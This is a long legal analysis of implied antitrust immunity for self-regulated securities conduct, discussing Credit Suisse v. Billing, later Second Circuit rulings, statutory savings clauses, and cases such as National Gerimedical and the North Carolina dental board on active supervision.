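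He began by noting how fine the SEC's distinctions are. Under the SEC's 2005 guidance, an underwriter may ask how many shares a customer wants to hold in three to six months and at what prices they might buy them, but not whether the customer plans to place orders as soon as trading begins, and at what prices. The rules on commissions are similar. *Securities Regulation in the Shadow of the Antitrust Laws* (Kling 2011) explains that an underwriter may not demand that a customer buy something else in return for IPO shares, but may favor customers who have already bought its other services at a reasonable rate.

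The same evidence can also suggest either lawful or unlawful conduct. Suppose a banker's notes record that a fund "will add to its position above $30". The fund may have made a laddering promise, or it may have told the banker that it liked the company and planned to keep buying for months. A jury could reasonably reach either conclusion. Investors could also sue in courts all over the country, where judges and juries with no expertise in securities would probably disagree about similar facts.

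Breyer expected banks facing triple damages to give up "a wide range of joint conduct that the securities law permits or encourages", and he thought this would harm the market for new shares. He conceded that antitrust suits risk deterring lawful conduct in every industry, but considered the risk unusually high for underwriters. Members of a syndicate have to talk to each other to sell the shares, while most companies that fear an accusation of conspiracy can stop talking to their competitors.

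Breyer also thought investors had little need for antitrust law here. The SEC was enforcing its rules against these practices, and it had to consider competition when making them. Investors could claim damages under the securities laws, and some were already suing over nearly identical conduct. Congress had recently made securities class actions harder to bring, and Breyer did not want investors to avoid those restrictions by presenting a securities complaint as an antitrust case.

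Breyer's concern about lost cooperation is reasonable, but part of his argument is inconsistent. He doubted that ordinary judges and juries could tell lawful book-building from laddering, yet he relied on securities suits, in which they must do just that. Securities suits do differ in that they don't carry triple damages and plaintiffs must satisfy stricter rules to start one. The risk of error therefore counts against antitrust suits mainly because mistakes in them cost more, which follows from Congress's decision to triple the damages.

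The Nasdaq scandal is another reason to be cautious about relying on the SEC. In the early 1990s the agency already had to consider how its rules affected competition, yet it was slow to investigate the dealers' quoting convention. In its *Billing* brief, the government cited the Nasdaq case as an example of antitrust enforcement in the securities markets and said that such enforcement had saved consumers billions of dollars. Those dealers would have had a better chance of immunity after *Billing*, since price quotations are central to a market that the SEC regulates. The investors could have answered that a court does not need to make fine distinctions to identify collusion when a dealer telephones a competitor to complain that it is quoting in eighths.

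### The Solicitor General's proposal

The government had offered the Court a narrower solution. Solicitor General Paul Clement signed the brief with lawyers from the Justice Department, the SEC and the FTC, so the agencies that had disagreed in the lower courts now took a common position. They proposed immunity for whatever the securities laws permit, and for other conduct "inextricably intertwined" with it. Under this proposal, plaintiffs could not ask a jury to infer a conspiracy from the fact that underwriters had met, exchanged information about customers or asked investors lawful questions. But a suit over an illegal agreement could proceed if a court could separate the agreement from this permitted work.

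The Department of Justice gave the example of underwriters who use a road show to divide up territories for their new branch offices. The road show is lawful and the SEC regulates it, but the deal on territories has nothing to do with selling the shares. The Department compared this to the rule for lobbying. Competitors may lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law, but a price-fixing agreement they reach at a lobbying meeting is still illegal. Courts had been distinguishing joint lobbying from such agreements for decades.

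Under this approach, both lower courts were wrong. The complaint's opening summary accused the banks of laddering, but its detailed paragraphs alleged mainly that the banks had asked customers how many shares they would buy later and at what prices. Some of those questions may have been lawful. Clement wanted to give the investors a chance to rewrite the complaint without relying on permitted conduct. If it became clear at any later stage that they could not prove their case without relying on that conduct, the judge would have to rule for the banks.

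Breyer replied that the proposal did not solve "the difficulty of drawing a complex, sinuous line" between permitted and forbidden conduct (quoted in the ABA Journal's *SG View Fails in Antitrust Case*). This is true, but under the proposal investors would lose whenever a court could not separate lawful conduct from unlawful. The Court had also given defendants more protection four weeks earlier, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, by requiring antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that make an illegal agreement plausible. Banks would still have faced the expense of litigation and the chance that a judge would wrongly let a case go to trial. Breyer evidently thought these risks were enough to change their behavior, but no court had tried the narrower rule.

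The brief also pointed out that Congress could end private suits for triple damages and leave the Justice Department free to sue, which the Court could not easily do. Breyer worried mainly about private suits in many courts, but implied immunity has no obvious exception for suits by the government.

### Stevens and Thomas

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the banks should win, but he would have decided the case under antitrust law. He regarded underwriters' agreements on price and terms as joint ventures that help competition and almost never violate section 1. Once trading starts, a new share competes with every other security on the market, so he called it "frivolous" to suggest that a syndicate could restrain trade there by manipulating the terms of an IPO. The banks might have taken money that belonged to the companies they were advising, but he thought that would breach their duty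 to those companies without giving investors an antitrust claim.

According to Troutman's *Supreme Court Finds Implied Antitrust Immunity in IPO Laddering Dispute*, a law firm's summary, Stevens also refused to base his decision on the burdens of litigation or the risk of judicial mistakes. His approach would have ended the suit without limiting the reach of antitrust law in other securities cases. It works well for a single syndicate selling one company's shares, but is less convincing for the conspiracy the investors alleged, in which the leading banks agreed on terms to impose in hundreds of separate offerings.

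Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, disputed Breyer's premise that the securities laws do not mention antitrust law and so leave courts to infer what Congress wanted. He argued that the Court had found an implied repeal of remedies that Congress expressly preserved through savings clauses in both the 1933 and 1934 acts. The Congressional Research Service's *"Clear Incompatibility" Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity* (2007) quotes the clauses, under which each act's remedies supplement "any and all other rights and remedies" that a plaintiff may have. An antitrust claim for damages is such a remedy, and the Sherman Act was more than forty years old when Congress wrote the clauses.

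Breyer noted that the government had made this argument in *Gordon* and lost. If the clauses preserve every antitrust suit, the investors in *Gordon* should have recovered damages for commissions that the SEC had allowed. Neither clause mentions antitrust law, unlike the savings clause in the manufactured-homes statute, so a court could read them as preserving only remedies that do not interfere with the SEC's work. Even then, the clauses should make a court more reluctant to find interference. Thomas was right that statutes with such language are not simply silent. But a savings clause does not create a claim, so under Stevens's view of the merits the investors would have lost even if Thomas had been right about the clauses.

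### Whether Billing fits the earlier cases

Most of the criticism in law journals concerned the Court's inference of immunity from SEC supervision. Kling, who defends the decision, cites student notes by Luitgard Chambers, Stacey Sheely Chubbuck and Justin Lacour, among others. Critics argued that conduct the SEC can review should not be immune unless the SEC has actually permitted it. Some also worried that securities firms would have less reason to avoid anticompetitive conduct if nobody could bring an antitrust suit.

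Kling answers that the SEC's disapproval had not prevented immunity before. By the time the Court decided *Gordon*, the SEC had abolished fixed commissions, and in *NASD* it had recently asked the association to prohibit some of the challenged agreements. Rebarber, in *Credit Suisse v. Billing*, likewise calls the decision a narrow and consistent extension of precedent. But *Gordon* and *NASD* show only that the SEC can change its mind without exposing firms to liability for what it used to allow. *Billing* was the first of the Court's securities cases to hold that a practice can be immune even if the SEC has never allowed it.

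The Court also reasoned differently than in the earlier cases. The law firm Wiggin and Dana (2019) counts about 19 of the 32 pages in the *Gordon* majority opinion as a history of fixed commissions and the gradual move away from them. That history mattered because it showed an agency making decisions that an antitrust court might have overruled. A similar history of laddering would have shown only repeated warnings and enforcement. Breyer relied instead on a prediction about how courts would err and how banks would react.

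Kling's second argument concerns the SEC's incentives. Suppose the SEC wants banks to ask customers about their long-term plans but not about their immediate orders. If courts often mistake the lawful question for the unlawful one, the SEC might permit both to protect banks from antitrust suits. Broad immunity would let it keep the stricter rule. This could happen, but the SEC's record on laddering suggests otherwise. The agency kept condemning the practice for more than forty years while the banks' immunity was unsettled.

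*Billing* can meet *Silver*'s test of "the minimum extent necessary" only if no smaller immunity would have been enough. Breyer concluded that none would have been, because he found no "practical way to confine antitrust suits" to conduct that the SEC forbids. But he reached this conclusion from the complaints alone, without any evidence, and after the SEC had joined a brief proposing a way to confine them. In *Silver*, the New York Stock Exchange had also faced triple damages for misjudging the limits of its authority, and Justice Goldberg thought the rule of reason gave it enough breathing space. Wesley had similarly reasoned in the Second Circuit that antitrust courts can consider regulation when they decide whether conduct is unlawful, so they do not need to grant immunity every time the two laws are in tension.

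*Billing* is therefore hard to reconcile with *Silver*'s limit. A defendant that can show antitrust suits would discourage useful conduct no longer has to show that regulation would fail without immunity. Kling expects the extent of the SEC's authority and oversight to decide most future cases, because the Court defined incompatibility so broadly. *The Doctrine of Implied Repeal and the Federal Instrumentality Rule* places the decision at the end of a gradual loosening that began with the securities cases of the 1970s.

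An SRO can use the same reasoning as the banks, with the added advantage that an agency may have approved its rules. But it still needs a regulator with legal power over the conduct and a record of using that power. An industry body that answers to no agency would fail on both points, even if an antitrust suit might discourage useful cooperation. The decision has had less effect outside finance, even on supervised conduct. Weinstein (2019) found in *Financial Regulation in the (Receding) Shadow of Antitrust* that courts had applied it narrowly there.

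## Later rulings and statutes that limit implied immunity

Four years before *Billing*, the Second Circuit granted immunity for conduct that an SEC rule prohibited. That court's reading of the doctrine matters to much of the securities industry because its territory includes New York. Courts elsewhere have sometimes been less willing to grant immunity. Congress has also ruled out implied immunity in at least two statutes.

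### Options traded on one exchange at a time

A stock option gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. In early 1999, investors filed more than twenty class actions accusing five exchanges and their market makers of agreeing to trade each option on only one exchange. Without that agreement, exchanges would have competed for orders in the same option, and investors could have looked for the best price.

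The SEC changed its position several times on whether exchanges could list the same options, as Judge Amalya Kearse explained in *In re Stock Exchanges Options Trading Antitrust Litigation* (2003). In 1976 the agency let the Chicago Board Options Exchange list options that another exchange already traded. The next year it asked all the exchanges to stop adding options while it studied the market. In 1980 it approved the exchanges' joint plan to list each new stock option on only one exchange and assign the listings in rotation, because it feared that wider trading would fragment the market and hurt the regional exchanges.

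In 1989 the SEC reversed itself and adopted Rule 19c-5. Under the rule, an exchange could still decide on its own not to list an option that another exchange traded, but it could not agree with other exchanges not to list it. The SEC's chairman then spent two and a half years asking the exchanges to delay the competition the rule allowed. By the end of 1994 every stock option was eligible for trading on several exchanges, and the investors sued only over options they bought after that. In September 2000 the SEC censured some of the exchanges for continuing to obstruct multiple listing, sometimes by threatening or harassing member firms that proposed it.

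The SEC and the Justice Department told the trial court that the exchanges should not have immunity. The SEC wrote that it had "addressed the precise conduct at issue" and decided to prohibit it. The Justice Department suggested that any injunction could exempt conduct the SEC might later permit.

Kearse nevertheless ruled for the exchanges. The Securities Exchange Act did not forbid exclusive listing, so the SEC could permit it again. In her view immunity depended on "the Commission's authority to permit conduct that the antitrust laws would prohibit", whatever the agency's current position. She also held that the agencies' opinion on immunity did not bind the court. The investors had relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of the statute it administers. Kearse answered that *Chevron* did not cover which of two statutes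 prevails. The Supreme Court has since abandoned that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so courts have even less reason to defer to an agency that opposes immunity for the firms it supervises.

The U.S. Department of Justice filed another brief after the ruling, again asking whether conduct that an SEC rule prohibits can be immune. Its position was the better one on these facts, because its proposed exception would have left the SEC free to change its policy, and damages would have punished only conduct that the SEC prohibited at the time. The exchanges could fairly complain about the mixed signals they received between 1990 and 1992, but the investors' claims began later. The ruling stood, and the Second Circuit relied on it again in 2009.

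Kearse illustrated a limit of her test with two earlier cases from her court. In *Strobl v. New York Mercantile Exchange* (1985), defendants accused of manipulating commodity prices had no immunity because the Commodity Exchange Act itself forbids manipulation, so the regulator could not permit it. In *Northeastern Telephone v. AT&T* (1981), the court refused immunity because the communications statute did not expressly authorize the regulator to approve equipment designs that unreasonably restricted competition. A statutory ban is therefore much stronger evidence against immunity than the same ban in an agency's rule, which the agency can repeal.

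Immunity may apply even when an agency has not regulated a practice. In *Friedman v. Salomon/Smith Barney* (2002), investors accused underwriters of propping up the price of new shares by stopping customers from quickly reselling them. According to the opinion on Justia, both sides agreed that the SEC had not regulated such price support once public trading began. The Second Circuit still found immunity, because the SEC knew about the practice, had power over it and had chosen not to prohibit it.

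### Fees for borrowing shares

In *Electronic Trading Group v. Banc of America Securities* (2009), a trading firm's suit against several large brokers, the Second Circuit applied the Supreme Court's four considerations from *Billing* to short selling. A short seller bets that a share price will fall. If she borrows 100 shares, sells them for $5,000 and later buys replacements for $4,000 to return to the lender, she makes $1,000 minus fees, including one for borrowing the shares. The lender is usually a prime broker, a firm that provides this and other services to professional investors, and it charges more for shares that are hard to find.

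Electronic Trading Group alleged that since April 2000 the prime brokers had agreed which shares to call hard to borrow, whether or not they were scarce, and had set minimum fees for borrowing them. If true, this was price-fixing among competitors, and nobody claimed that the SEC had approved it.

Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs began by observing that the answer would depend largely on how broadly the court described the conduct. The plaintiff would win the point if the court asked whether the SEC actively regulated the price of borrowed shares, while the brokers would win it if the court asked whether short selling was central to securities regulation. Jacobs therefore went through *Billing* to see what the Supreme Court had examined at each step, and he described the brokers' conduct at the same level of generality.

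| Consideration | Conduct examined in *Billing* | Conduct examined in the short-selling case |
|---|---|---|
| Is it central to the regulated market? | The whole process of selling new shares | Short selling |
| Does the agency have power over it? | The underwriters' role, and their dealings with customers | The prime brokers' role, and their borrowing fees |
| Does the agency use that power? | The underwriters' role | The prime brokers' role |
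| Would an antitrust suit cause a conflict? | The alleged laddering, tying and excessive commissions | The alleged fixing of borrowing fees |

The brokers won on all four factors. The SEC had broad power over short sales, although Jacobs acknowledged that none of the provisions he relied on explicitly mentioned borrowing fees. It had used that power in 2004 to adopt Regulation SHO, which requires a broker to borrow the shares, or reasonably believe it can, before accepting a short seller's order. Jacobs also cited the SEC's public discussion of securities lending on September 29 and 30, 2009. He conceded that neither the regulation nor the meeting focused on fees, but thought it enough that both concerned the brokers' role.

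The third consideration was supposed to show that a regulator was serving the purpose of antitrust law, and this evidence for it is weak. In *Gordon*, the SEC had studied commission rates for years and had forced the exchanges to change them. In this case, the SEC had regulated a different part of the transaction, and the appeals court heard argument on the second day of the SEC's meeting. Jacobs described the conduct as the prime brokers' "role", which allowed him to count supervision of how brokers find shares as supervision of what they charge.

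Jacobs's argument about conflict is stronger. To comply with Regulation SHO, brokers often have to call one another to ask which shares are available and at what price. As in *Billing*, brokers afraid that a jury would misread those calls might stop making them. Jacobs added that the SEC might someday regulate the fees itself. But a minimum fee doesn't help a broker find shares, and an antitrust court could have considered the need for these calls when deciding whether the brokers had made an illegal agreement.

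In 2010, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Electronic Trading Group, LLC v. Banc of America Securities LLC*, which left the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it. Jacobs had left later courts some freedom by writing that other cases might call for broader or narrower descriptions, and by not saying how a court should rule when some of the four considerations favor immunity and others do not.

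### Bids for whole companies

A year earlier, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts had refused immunity in a case about corporate takeovers. Shareholders accused private equity firms, including Bain Capital and Blackstone, of colluding when they bought public companies in leveraged buyouts, which are purchases made largely with borrowed money. The shareholders alleged an agreement to divide up the market for deals worth more than $2.5 billion each between 2003 and 2008, but did not object to the common practice of bidding jointly for a single large company. According to the shareholders, the firms submitted sham bids, agreed not to bid against each other and let "losing" bidders share in the purchase. If so, shareholders had sold their companies for too little.

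The firms argued that the SEC already supervised these deals, because a target company had to make many filings with it. Harrington (2008), in *Kirk Dahl, et al. v. Bain Capital Partners, LLC*, rejected the argument on all four considerations. He wrote that the SEC required disclosures but did not "substantively regulate" how the firms conducted their purchases. He also noted the shareholders' allegations that the firms were exempt from the Investment Company Act and that their partners and employees did not have to register as investment advisers. He therefore saw no regulation of the conduct that an antitrust suit could conflict with. He cited *Pennsylvania Avenue Funds v. Borey* (2008), in which a federal judge in Washington State had also refused immunity where the SEC did not regulate the substance of the defendants' conduct.

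It makes sense not to infer immunity from disclosure requirements alone. Requiring a firm to report a deal informs investors, but it does not show that any official has considered whether the deal harms competition or has the power to stop it. Nearly every large American company files reports with the SEC, so immunity based on filing alone would cover much of the economy.

Harrington was less persuasive when he called the buyouts private transactions that the securities laws did not regulate, since the companies' shares traded on public markets. He did not discuss *Finnegan v. Campeau* (1990), in which the Second Circuit held that the federal statute on takeover offers displaced antitrust law when rival bidders for a company made an agreement. He did not have to follow that court, but a judge in New York would have had to distinguish the case, and might have described the conduct as bidding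 for publicly traded shares, which the SEC does regulate. Part of the factual basis for his ruling has also changed, because advisers to large private equity funds have generally had to register with the SEC since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. However, registration gives the agency no obvious reason to approve an agreement not to bid.

The ruling only allowed the suit to continue and did not decide whether the firms had colluded. The shareholders went on to obtain settlements of nearly $600 million, according to their lawyers at Robins Kaplan in *In re Kirk Dahl, et al. v. Bain Capital Partners, LLC*.

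### A boycott in the stock-lending market

Within a decade of the short-selling decision, another lawsuit in New York challenged prime brokers' conduct in lending shares. Pension funds and a trading firm alleged that six large banks had boycotted new companies that threatened the banks' role as middlemen. One of these companies, AQS, ran an electronic market where borrowers and lenders could see prices. The banks allegedly refused to use it and threatened to withdraw services from hedge funds that did. AQS had raised about $100 million, but in 2016 it sold its assets for less than $5 million to EquiLend, which the banks partly owned.

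Failla (2018), in *Iowa Public Employees' Retirement System v. Merrill Lynch*, let the suit go forward but did not refuse immunity, because implied immunity was not among the five main grounds she listed for the banks' motion to dismiss. The banks argued that the conspiracy was implausible, that most of the alleged conduct was lawful, that the plaintiffs were the wrong parties to bring the suit, that they had sued too late, and that a related claim for unjust enrichment also failed.

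The short-selling decision, which involved the same kind of transaction and several of the same banks, would have given some support to a claim of immunity. The banks would probably have had the most trouble with the fourth consideration. Brokers have to talk to each other to find shares, but they do not have to threaten customers who use a competitor's trading system. A court could stop the threats without discouraging anything that Regulation SHO requires.

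The complaint also challenges the significance of the SEC's 2009 meeting, which Jacobs had treated as a sign of active supervision. According to the plaintiffs, representatives of several banks met privately beforehand and agreed to oppose AQS and disparage it at the meeting. The banks replied that competitors may lawfully coordinate what they tell a public official. If the allegation is true, the SEC was hearing about the market from firms that had agreed to keep a rival out of it, and despite being active, it may have learned little about the restraint they wanted to hide.

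The banks also argued that decisions made through EquiLend should be judged under the rule of reason because it was a joint venture. But Failla held that the plaintiffs had plausibly described EquiLend as a front for separate competitors, and that the alleged boycott would be unlawful per se.

### When the statute names antitrust law

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to share their networks with new competitors, under the supervision of federal and state regulators. Its antitrust savings clause provided that nothing in the Act should "modify, impair, or supersede" the applicability of the antitrust laws.

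The Supreme Court applied that clause in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A New York law firm that bought its local service from AT&T claimed that Verizon had filled orders from AT&T and other rivals slowly to drive away their customers. Regulators had already investigated how Verizon treated its rivals, and the company had agreed to pay $3 million to the U.S. Treasury and $10 million to the rivals. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that such a detailed enforcement scheme would in some respects be "a good candidate" for implied immunity, since an antitrust court might well contradict the regulators, but that the savings clause ruled immunity out.

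The law firm still lost, because a clause that preserves antitrust law leaves it unchanged, and antitrust law seldom requires a single company to help its competitors. Verizon's duty to share its network came from the 1996 Act, and breaking that duty did not create an antitrust claim. Scalia also thought courts should be slow to expand antitrust law where a regulator was already dealing with the problem. Supervision can therefore help a defendant even without immunity, because it makes judges less willing to accept a new theory of liability. It should help much less against a charge that competitors agreed to exclude someone, because that theory is old.

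Section 6 of the Dodd-Frank Act uses the same three verbs and provides that nothing in the Act or its amendments to other laws shall "modify, impair, or supersede" the operation of the antitrust laws, "unless otherwise specified". The Act gave federal agencies broad new powers over derivatives called swaps. Without section 6, swap dealers accused of collusion could have argued that those powers displaced antitrust law, much as the underwriters did in *Billing*.

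The clause covers only what Dodd-Frank enacted. It does not repeal the immunity that courts had inferred from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, so underwriters who sell new shares can still rely on *Billing*. A case could be difficult if the SEC's power over some conduct came partly from the 1934 act and partly from a Dodd-Frank amendment. The plaintiff would point to the clause, and the defendant would argue that the older provisions were enough to support immunity on their own.

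Both clauses name the antitrust laws, unlike the clauses Justice Thomas relied on in his *Billing* dissent. A legislature that wants to preserve antitrust suits should also name the antitrust laws in its statute.

### Three ways to write the statute

A legislature that creates a supervised SRO can write an express exemption, include an antitrust savings clause or leave the subject out.

An express exemption gives the SRO the most certainty, and the exemption's sponsors can make it as narrow as they like. It could cover only rules that the supervising agency has approved and sanctions that the agency can review. An exemption limited in this way would have left the Nasdaq dealers' unwritten pricing custom open to suit. An exemption could also limit remedies without abolishing liability. The Local Government Antitrust Act of 1984, for example, protects cities and counties from antitrust damages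 but allows injunctions against them. The main risk is careless drafting, since a broad exemption for an SRO's "activities" might protect members who use the organization to exclude a rival.

With a savings clause, anyone the SRO excludes can still bring an antitrust claim, and the threat of damages still discourages abuse. The SRO may win under the rule of reason, but it may have to defend its rules in court repeatedly. The prospect of that expense deterred the investment bankers in 1935. A statute can reduce the problem by combining a general savings clause with a specific exemption for the few restraints the SRO cannot work without.

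If the statute does not address immunity, judges will decide whether it applies, and the supervising agency's view may not persuade them. The SRO will have to show what powers the agency has and how it has used them, which is hard to do in its first years. The outcome will then depend largely on whether the court describes the disputed conduct as a single exclusion or as the regulation of a whole industry. Defendants may have to decide whether to settle before the court rules on immunity. By the time a trial judge found the options exchanges immune in 2001, four of the five exchanges and eighteen market makers had agreed to pay the investors more than $84 million.

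## Three cases in which supervision was missing

The options exchanges and prime brokers were in a business that an agency had power over, but many organizations that exclude competitors are not. Between 1981 and 2015, the Supreme Court decided antitrust claims against a health insurer, a buying cooperative and a state dental board. Each had excluded someone without any public official reviewing the decision. None of them had immunity, although the cooperative won its main argument on other grounds.

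### The hospital that Blue Cross turned away

Congress concluded in 1974 that the country was building hospitals it did not need. A Senate committee cited an estimate of more than 67,000 surplus beds by 1975 and reported that health care "does not respond to classic marketplace forces". The National Health Planning and Resources Development Act therefore set up local planning bodies to study each area's needs and discourage duplicate facilities. These bodies had no regulatory power over hospitals. The Act left regulation to state agencies, which were supposed to require a "certificate of need" before anyone built a new hospital.

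In Kansas City, the planning body was a federally funded private nonprofit corporation. It found that the area had too many hospital beds and announced that it would not approve any more. National Gerimedical, a new private hospital, therefore did not apply for approval before building. Missouri had licensed the hospital, and no state agency had authority to review its construction.

Blue Cross of Kansas City, a nonprofit insurer, had announced in 1976 that it would not reimburse projects the planning bodies had not approved. It refused to accept National Gerimedical as a participating hospital, although every other acute-care hospital in its area participated. Blue Cross paid participating hospitals directly and in full. When a subscriber used a nonparticipating hospital, Blue Cross sent the subscriber 80 percent of the cost. National Gerimedical would have had to collect a $5,000 bill from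 a patient who had received only $4,000 from Blue Cross.

The hospital sued, alleging that Blue Cross had conspired with the planning body. Two lower courts held that the planning statute had impliedly displaced antitrust law. In *National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed them.

Justice Lewis Powell, who had also written the majority opinion in *NASD*, found that the refusal was "neither compelled nor approved by any governmental regulatory body". The planning body had never formally asked Blue Cross to turn the hospital away. Even if it had, Powell wrote, the request would have been only "the advice of a private planning body". The antitrust suit therefore did not conflict with any regulator's order.

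Blue Cross relied on a clause that told planning bodies to seek private help in carrying out their plans. Powell answered that Congress expected the planning bodies to work mainly by persuasion. If an insurer could punish a hospital for ignoring their advice and then claim immunity, the advice would have more force than Congress had given it. Congress could have given these bodies more power, as it did in another section of the Act that made some federal spending conditional on their approval.

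Missouri's history supports Powell. Under an agreement with the federal government, hospitals that built without approval lost part of their federal reimbursement. Missouri chose not to renew that agreement in 1976. Blue Cross's policy imposed a similar financial penalty, so immunity would have protected a private version of a control that the state had just given up. Missouri later began requiring certificates of need, and Powell thought the case would probably not have arisen if the state had required them earlier.

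Powell also refused to immunize everything that insurers and hospitals did in response to health planning. He saw some force in the argument for blanket immunity, because Congress had doubted in 1974 that competition worked in health care. But the Court had rejected such immunity for shipping and electric power, where Congress had also replaced some competition with regulation. Congress had also added promoting competition to the planning bodies' goals in 1979.

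Part of this reasoning is hard to reconcile with *NASD*. Powell wrote that courts are especially reluctant to infer immunity when no governmental entity has considered a decision's "antitrust implications". Justice White had made much the same complaint in *NASD* about the SEC's silence on mutual fund contracts, but Powell found immunity anyway. The two opinions are consistent if an agency's power to regulate a practice matters more than whether it has considered the practice. The SEC could have restricted the fund contracts at any time, so a court could treat its inaction as a choice. The Kansas City planners had no power over Blue Cross, so their approval of its policy would not have been a regulatory decision.

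Powell accepted that Blue Cross might have acted with "only the highest of motives", but this did not give the insurer immunity either. The good-faith test that Justice Stewart had proposed for exchanges in his *Silver* dissent would have favored Blue Cross much more.

Powell suggested in a footnote that immunity might still be necessary if a planning body had expressly advocated cost-saving cooperation among health care providers. He contrasted this with an insurer's refusal to deal with a hospital that had ignored advice. The Court did not decide whether the refusal was illegal, and it told the lower court to consider the economic context.

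### An expulsion from a buying cooperative

Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest. It sold supplies to members and nonmembers at the same price, but at the end of each year it distributed its profits to members in proportion to what they had bought, so members paid less in the end. Members could also use its warehouses.

Pacific Stationery, which sold both wholesale and retail, had been a member since 1958. In 1974 the cooperative barred members from doing both, but it let Pacific stay. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Pacific said they were punishing it for its wholesale business, while the cooperative said Pacific had broken a bylaw by failing to report a change of ownership. Pacific had received about $10,000 in rebates that year, just over 0.1 percent of its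 sales.

Like Silver, Pacific had lost a commercial advantage without a chance to defend itself, and the Ninth Circuit thought *Silver* decided the case. A section of the Robinson-Patman Act, a statute against price discrimination, allows cooperatives to pay rebates to their members, and the court read this permission as a mandate for self-regulation. Such a mandate would normally entitle the cooperative to rule-of-reason analysis, but the court held that, under *Silver*, this depended on fair procedure. Because the cooperative had given Pacific no hearing, the court held the expulsion unlawful per se.

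The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery and Printing Co.* (1985), with no dissents and two justices not participating. Justice William Brennan wrote that the rebate section protected cooperatives only from the ban on price discrimination and did not authorize them to police an industry. Unlike the exchange in *Silver*, the cooperative had no statutory duty to regulate its members, so the Court had no antitrust exception to grant or to make conditional on procedural safeguards.

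According to the opinion on FindLaw, the lack of a hearing "can in no sense determine the antitrust analysis". If the expulsion was a per se violation, Brennan wrote, "no amount of procedural protection would save it". If it was otherwise lawful, the lack of a hearing could not make it a per se violation, because antitrust law does not itself require joint ventures to hold hearings.

Brennan then explained that the Court had generally found conduct unlawful per se when firms tried to cut competitors off from relationships they needed to compete, either directly or by pressuring suppliers or customers. He cited *Silver* as an example, because the exchange had denied Silver necessary access to its members. But a buying cooperative usually helps competition by letting small shops buy and store goods as efficiently as larger ones. It also needs rules to function, and a rule about reporting changes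 of ownership may help it check whether its members can pay their bills. Brennan therefore would not presume that an expulsion harmed competition unless the cooperative had "market power or exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition".

If a cooperative is one of five wholesalers that supply paper to a city's shops, a shop it expels can buy from the other four, and other shops will still compete for the same customers. If the cooperative instead controls the only warehouse that can supply the city, expulsion could put the shop out of business, and the per se rule might apply. Brennan noted that unequal terms, even without a complete cutoff, could also justify the per se rule if they put a competitor at a severe disadvantage.

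Pacific lost its per se argument because it had relied on the missing hearing and alleged nothing about the cooperative's market power. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the appeals court to review the trial judge's finding, under the rule of reason, that the expulsion had not harmed competition. Pacific's claim of retaliation could still matter there, because a court might infer that the members had meant to harm a competitor if the expulsion had no substantial connection to the purposes that justified the cooperative's practices.

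An industry body with no regulatory statute behind it can therefore still win an antitrust case, but only on the merits. Its position is weakest when firms cannot do business without its approval. The same test would presumably apply to a private AI standards body, although no court has considered one.

### The dental board and the teeth whiteners

A state can also shield private conduct from federal antitrust law under a separate doctrine called state-action immunity. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that controlled the sale of raisins, because the Sherman Act did not stop a state from restricting competition as a matter of its own policy. This immunity is based on respect for the states as sovereigns. An SRO that answers to the SEC does not need to show that its decisions are a state's policy, because implied immunity depends on a conflict between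 two federal statutes.

The leading case on boards made up of competitors is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). North Carolina had created an eight-member board to license dentists. Six members had to be practicing dentists elected by the state's other dentists. Hygienists elected the seventh member, and the governor appointed a consumer as the eighth.

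North Carolina dentists began whitening teeth in the 1990s. Many of them, including eight of the ten people on the state dental board during the dispute, earned substantial fees from it. By 2003 nondentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and few warned of harm to consumers. The board put one of its dentists in charge of an investigation. The hygienist and consumer members took no part.

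Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling nondentist teeth whiteners and product manufacturers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime. The board also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn its own licensees, and it advised shopping malls to consider removing whitening kiosks. The nondentists stopped offering the service in North Carolina.

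The state's dental statute did not specify whether teeth whitening was dentistry. The board could have adopted a formal rule, with the approval of an independent state commission, or asked a court for an injunction. Instead, it relied on letters that nobody outside the board had to approve. An agency that reviews only formal rules will miss letters like these, much as the SEC missed the Nasdaq quoting convention.

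The FTC filed a complaint in 2010. It found that the board had unreasonably restrained trade and cited "a wealth of evidence" suggesting that whitening by nondentists was safe. The board argued that it was a state agency and therefore immune. The Supreme Court ruled for the FTC by six votes to three.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a board needs active supervision by the state if "a controlling number" of its decision-makers work in the occupation it regulates. He was concerned that professionals can confuse their ethical standards with their financial interests without noticing, though he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. The board had official status, its members took an oath, and it had to obey state laws on administrative procedure, public records and open meetings. Kennedy concluded that even with features like these, it still resembled a private trade association with state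 power.

### What active supervision requires

A private party or a board controlled by competitors must meet two conditions to claim state-action immunity. The state must have clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition, and it must actively supervise the policy. The Court took this test from a 1980 case in which California had let wine merchants set prices. Everyone in the dental case assumed that the board met the first condition, and the board did not claim to meet the second. Kennedy therefore had no supervisory system to evaluate, but he listed four requirements that always apply:

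- The supervisor must review the substance of the decision as well as the procedure behind it.
- It must have the power to veto or modify particular decisions.
- It must actually decide, because the "mere potential for state supervision" is not enough.
- It must not be an active participant in the market.

An official without a dental practice would have had to examine whether state policy called for keeping nondentists out, and would have needed the power to withdraw the whitening letters if it did not. Checking that the board had met properly and recorded its vote would not have been enough. The state need not be involved daily, but its review must give "realistic assurance" that the restraint promotes state policy and not just the members' interests.

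FTC staff guidance (2015) is stricter about timing. In the staff's view, supervision must come before the restraint takes effect. The staff also looks at whether the supervisor gathered the information it needed, for example by holding hearings or studying the market. The guidance does not bind the FTC, but it suggests that an official who approves a restraint years later, after someone has sued, would be too late.

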